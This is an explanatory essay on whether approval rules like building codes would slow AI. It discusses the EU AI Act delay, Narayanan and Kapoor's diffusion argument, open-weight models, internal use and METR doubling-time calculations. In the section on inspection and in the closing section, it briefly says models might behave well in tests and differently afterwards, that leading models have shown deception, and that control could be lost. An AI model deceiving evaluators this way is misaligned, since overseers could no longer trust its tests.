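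The delay will have effects beyond 2027, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. Existing buildings usually get similar treatment when a code changes. A later start means more systems will be exempt, and their makers will have a reason to avoid redesigning them, just as the old renovation rules in American cities gave owners a reason not to renovate.

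The postponement doesn't cover the general-purpose models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers have had separate duties since August 2025. Companies with the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Axios reports that the Commission is now working on a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access.

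## Would similar rules slow capable AI?

Government reviews have so far delayed individual AI models by two or three weeks, while American building codes delayed tall timber buildings for years. But after a model is released, hospitals, banks and law firms still have to fit it into work that already has its own rules and habits, and people disagree about whether that will take years or decades.

### Invention and diffusion

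The best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and diffusion, the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

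Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners got little from replacing steam with electric motors until they also rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. So when Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal," they mean it is like electricity or the internet, and they do not claim it will matter little.

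Narayanan and Kapoor also offer evidence from dangerous or consequential uses of AI itself. In earlier work, they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they would commit a crime. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistics, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because nobody can easily foresee how a complicated model will behave outside testing.

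Epic's sepsis tool looked more accurate in testing than it was. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do to treat sepsis, so its predictions were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

However, this faulty tool spread widely without clearance, so it is better evidence that complicated models are hard to test than that they spread slowly in medicine. Where AI does spread slowly in safety-critical work, approval rules may be causing a good part of the delay.

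Law is only one of several things that slow the spread of AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists it beside learning curves, safety and organisational change. Removing an approval rule would leave the others in place and might change little, as when Washington State loosened its rules on siting manufactured homes and shipments stayed about the same. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity did, but notes that new technologies usually take longer to spread than even the best-informed observers expect.

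Narayanan and Kapoor have held to this argument as AI has improved quickly. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but that the speed of human and organisational change will still set the pace for society. They also want to remove some of the obstacles. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the useful question is then how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. Oregon did something similar for tall timber when it approved the new rules two years before they were published.

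### Is AI normal?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by the blogger oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but argues that slow adoption reflects institutions and reveals little about the technology they are adopting. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours, and they suggest that AI may be spreading no faster than the personal computer did. The essay argues that smartphones and social media, which spread in years instead of decades, are a better comparison, and that a survey of individuals misses companies that build AI into their own software.

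Each comparison fits part of the record. Chat assistants have spread like smartphones, while diagnostic software that a clinic has to buy, bill for and build a routine around has spread more like electric motors. The survey is also more than two years old, and the models in use then were far weaker.

A stronger challenge to the electricity comparison is that factories had to reorganise because a motor does only one thing. If an AI system could do a whole job as a remote employee does, a company could give it an existing post and change little else. Reorganisation would then cause less delay, but a rule that only a licensed person may sign a prescription or a structural drawing would still apply. Approval and licensing rules could therefore account for a larger share of the delay as AI becomes more capable.

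### Technologies that governments held back

Governments let cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers spread with few rules at first, but they have tightly restricted human cloning, human genetic engineering and nuclear power. An AI system that took over the work of managers would upset far more people than the early car did, so a permissive start may not last. Governments could also control the supply of advanced chips, which only a few very expensive factories can make. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* accepts that slowing AI would be hard to do well, but argues that people who take on enormous technical problems in AI safety should not dismiss slowing AI because it is difficult.

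Nuclear power is the most often cited of these examples and the least clear. Reactors are complicated, use parts made in small numbers and need large crews, so they might have lost to gas and solar power even without the regulation that supporters blame for their cost. The effect of the federal code for mobile homes is also uncertain, because the code was introduced as sales were collapsing for other reasons.

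### Professions with something to lose

*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong written after ChatGPT appeared, predicts that the pressure for rules will come from people whose work AI threatens. Earlier automation mostly threatened manual workers, but language models threaten lawyers, doctors, journalists and civil servants, who have close ties to legislators and can try the models themselves at home. The post predicts that they will win bans on AI in some professions, more occupational licensing, liability for developers, and licences that favour large AI companies willing to stay out of protected fields. According to the post, these rules are unlikely to be well designed for safety.

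One reader argues in a reply to the post that this coalition will not hold. Lawyers can defeat an invention that hurts them and helps everyone else a little, but AI promises large gains to almost everyone, including the people whose jobs it threatens. Washington would also fear losing its lead to China. And a law that greatly slowed AI would need the support of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts and the agencies that enforce it, so large technology companies could stop it by winning over any one of the five.

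The post argues that agencies can stretch powers they already have, as one did in the pandemic when it halted evictions without a new law. The Supreme Court later ended that moratorium, so the method has limits. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic switch off two models without a new law, which fits the post's view better than the critic's. States, which issue most professional licences, can also act without the federal government.

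The building record supports the prediction in part. Plumbers did keep plastic pipe out of some cities, and heavily unionised towns were slower to accept cheaper methods. Yet plastic pipe eventually prevailed, because each local restriction protected only one trade in one place. Illinois's ban on AI therapy has the same weakness, since anyone in the state can still open a general chatbot. Such protection is likely to slow the replacement of professionals much more than the development of AI, though the post predicts that both will slow. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how development could also be slowed if worries about work combine with a wider public distrust of AI until politicians restrict the more advanced systems.

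### Ways around a permit

Competition is the first reason to doubt that delays would last. If one country lets AI do work that others reserve for people, it gets cheaper services, and the others have to follow or fall behind. Firms face similar pressure, since a careful company can lose customers to a reckless one.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the country that deploys a bad system suffers most of the resulting accidents, so it has a reason to regulate even if its rivals do not. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where the danger was local. In 2024 American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills, despite talk of a race with China. New York has kept driverless taxis off its streets while they operate in Texas and California, and has so far accepted the drawbacks. A rule that binds all firms removes the advantage of rushing. The reply is weaker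 for the development of frontier models, because a country could gain military or economic power from them and the harm could fall elsewhere.

AI could also do the compliance work. It can already draft applications and check drawings, and a regulator could use it to review them. This would cut the time spent on paperwork, but not the time needed for fire tests or clinical trials, which must run for the length of the fire or the treatment. If paperwork took three months of a five-month approval and AI did it instantly, two months would remain. Extra applications could still overload the office, as with plan-checking software.

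Users can turn to substitutes that need no approval, as patients do when they send a photograph of a mole to a general assistant. Professions are better protected from this than medical device makers, because the law often regulates the act rather than the tool. An assistant can explain a contract, but it can't represent a client in court. Such rules let AI give advice but still require a person's signature.

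Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. This limits how long a review of closed models can delay access to new capabilities. If open models are four months behind and a government holds closed ones for six, people can download an unreviewed open model that is better than any approved closed one. The review would then delay access by only four months, and it would steer users towards models that nobody can recall. Rules on use can still cover open models where rules on release can't, because a hospital or bank has to answer for the software it uses.

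### Use inside the developer's own company

A release permit does not restrict how a developer uses a model before applying for one. Before release, the company can use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. Most AI rules do not cover internal use, though the SAFE AI draft in Congress would.

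The more AI research AI can do, the more this gap matters. If AI speeds up the work a lot, requiring approval at release leaves the developer with a growing lead over everyone outside, including the officials who are supposed to review its models. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended parts of the research. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers, while AI did much better on tasks where a computer could check the answer. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. A good deal of AI research can be broken into pieces that a computer can check.

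Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and dangers of AI both come mainly from deployment, so regulators are right to focus on use. But a company that uses its own model internally is also deploying it, and it can see the model's work more closely than any customer and has the strongest commercial reason to rely on it. Delaying sales by a year could put pressure on the company, because revenue from customers pays for the next model, but a two-week delay would hardly affect it.

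### Seven differences from a building

The table compares a typical building with a typical AI system and gives the likely effect of each difference on approval rules.

| Feature | Building | AI system | Effect on slowing | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed to one lot, under one local official | Runs wherever there is a network connection | Local refusals do little, except for cars, robots and data centres | Only a large market can set the design |
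| Cost of copying | Each copy costs nearly as much as the first | Almost nothing | Most of the delay comes before approval | A condition of approval reaches every copy |
| Visibility to inspectors | Anyone can see a building site | Training and internal use are hidden | A gate catches only what the developer submits | Rules favour what outsiders can test |
| Reversibility | Correction is slow and expensive | Easy on the developer's servers, impossible after a download | Less need to delay hosted models than open ones | Consistent rules would favour hosted models |
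| Rate of change | Methods last for decades | New versions every few months | The same wait costs more | Approval shifts from products to processes |
| Legal default | Forbidden until an official permits it | Allowed unless a law intervenes | Little delay without new laws | Makers describe products as advisers |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly occupants and neighbours | Users, and sometimes strangers in other countries | Weak local pressure for gates against distant harm | Lawsuits reach only some of the harm |

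Because AI models are easy to copy, they can spread much faster after approval than new building methods. Mass timber needed factories, trained crews and a supply of panels, so even after approval it spread one building at a time, and officials could learn from the early ones. An approved AI model can reach millions of people on its first day. Staged release can restore some caution, as it did when California permitted driverless cars in one limited service area after another.

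AI development is harder to inspect than construction. A building inspector can check the wiring before the walls close, while an AI reviewer usually receives a finished model. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. Manufacturers misled the testers before the Grenfell fire, but the wall itself behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better detection can handle, since developers can examine a model's internal workings. If detection fails, a passed test is much weaker evidence for an AI model than for a floor panel.

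Reversibility is the one feature that favours lighter rules for some AI than for buildings. If a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, a mistaken approval does less harm, so it makes sense to allow more and watch closely. This doesn't apply to harm that continues after the model is withdrawn, such as data theft.

The legal default explains most of the difference in speed so far. But a clear rule can speed up adoption of a technology whose legal status is in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose numbers rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set requirements for them in 2016.

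They also warn about rules that fix categories too early. A law might treat every system used in hiring or insurance as high-risk, even if one rejects applicants and another only turns scanned forms into text. Or it might put heavy duties on every decision made without a human in the loop, which gives companies no reason to develop other kinds of oversight. Such rules steer design as the chassis requirement did, which kept factory-built houses similar to trailers for half a century.

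### What a fixed delay does

How far a required review sets the public back depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose the capability of the best model doubles every *T* months, and review delays every model's release by *d* months. The public is then using what the developer finished *d* months ago, so the best approved model has 2^(−*d*/*T*) of the capability of the best existing model. If *T* is four months, a two-month review leaves the public with 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, of that capability. A three-year wait, the length of one code cycle, spans nine doublings and leaves 1/512.

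METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By October the estimate was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The table applies all three values to delays from earlier in the record.

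| Delay | Doubling in 104 days | Doubling in 129 days | Doubling in 158 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| 30 days (limit in the June 2026 order) | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| 60 days | 67% | 72% | 77% |
| 20 weeks (a new English high-rise) | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| 3 years (one code cycle) | 1/1,500 | 1/360 | 1/120 |

If the frontier model can do a 16-hour task half the time, a 60-day delay at the middle rate leaves the public with a model that can do an 11.5-hour task about half the time, a difference many users would hardly notice. A three-year delay leaves them with a model that can do only tasks of less than three minutes at that success rate, which would rule out nearly everything that makes AI agents useful.

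The estimate has several weaknesses. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI does worse on messier work and that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so the results for the strongest models are inflated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's forum post, adds that the test has few very long tasks and that the human times for them are often guesses.

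The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, takes up a large share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so fast. The trend could also be steeper than the estimate, which leaves out the newest models. If the doubling time were two months, a two-month review would leave 50% instead of 71%.

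Whatever the exact number, a fixed delay postpones progress without slowing its rate. Both the frontier and the approved models keep doubling every *T* months, so a country with a permanent two-month review gets every advance two months late. A one-off tax on chips has much the same effect. If it doubles the price, a given budget buys half as many chips, so developers lose one doubling of computing power and then continue as before.

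### Delays that grow

An approval requirement slows the growth of approved capability if the wait for a decision keeps getting longer. An office that receives 120 applications a month and can decide 100, like the overloaded one in the permit example, has a backlog of 200 after ten months. A company that applies at that point waits two months, so the public receives ten months of progress in twelve. Approved capability then doubles every 4.8 months instead of every four.

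A limit on development has a larger effect because it slows the frontier itself. The next table compares what the public can use with what it could use without any rule, assuming a normal doubling time of four months.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month review | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Overloaded office (120 applications, capacity 100) | 71% | 50% | 35% |
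| Development at half speed | 35% | 13% | 4% |

Frontier models are less likely to overload a review office than the products built on them. A few companies release a few leading models a year, and each company would replace an outdated application with one for its newest model. Thousands of firms make hiring tools, diagnostic software and other specialised products, and their applications could easily overwhelm a small office, as builders' applications did in England.

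A fixed review could also slow frontier AI development if developers need to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* presents this as a central assumption in the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose forecast of slow progress depends on advanced AI being impossible to perfect in the laboratory alone. Self-driving cars took more than two decades partly because each improvement had to be proven on the road before the next, larger trial. Suppose each generation of a model takes four months to build, doubles capability and needs data from the users of the last one. A two-month review then lengthens each cycle to six months, and the developer gets two doublings a year instead of three.

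Coding models probably depend on this much less than cars do, because a computer can check whether a program runs and the developer's own engineers can supply the experience. A two-month review would therefore delay a coding model by about two months but could slow a care robot's progress by a third.

### Jobs, products and catastrophes

People want to slow AI for different reasons. Some want to protect workers from sudden change, some want products that do less harm, and some want to prevent a catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid or the loss of control over AI systems. A rule that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others.

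A rule that only licensed people may sign legal documents slows AI's effect on jobs, but it may do little to improve the legal advice that chatbots give, and it doesn't affect hacking. A product test, by contrast, can make hospitals safer while barely slowing adoption. A reviewer who checked which of the sepsis tool's inputs would exist before a doctor made the diagnosis would probably have found the antibiotics error, and that check would take only days.

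Slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan say this in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They point out that an attacker can skip an organisation's slow process for adopting technology, so friction can help attackers relative to defenders. If a hospital needs a year of approvals before it may use AI to find holes in its own network, while a criminal can start looking for them in an afternoon, a rule meant to make hospital software safer has made the hospital easier to attack.

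They prefer to defend through resilience, meaning systems that withstand an attack whatever tools the attacker used. They support funding AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also accept that a voluntary review before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they oppose licensing, partly because the head start would be only a few months, and partly because enforcement would require controlling open-weight models and eventually research.

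Building codes are closer to resilience measures than to licensing, in that a fire code requires walls that resist fire, whoever starts it, but doesn't restrict the sale of matches. The nearest AI equivalent would be a security code for the software that hospitals and power companies run.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm occurs, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An ordinary building permit meets only the first condition, since the builder would be at fault for a bad building and a legislature has authorised the code. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June met all three to some degree. A licensing requirement passed by Congress would still meet the first two, but people could read its terms and challenge them in court.

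Resilience is a weaker answer if the danger comes from the AI system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the most speculative risk, and expect people to trust a system with major tasks only after it has done minor ones well. Their critic replies that the uncertainty is more like that about nuclear war than that about an asteroid's path, which astronomers can resolve by measuring again. If the critic is right, the riskiest period may be when a company is using an unreleased model to build the next one, and neither a hospital's security nor a permit for customers would cover that use. A limit on internal use would, and it could do so without making the models already on sale less available.
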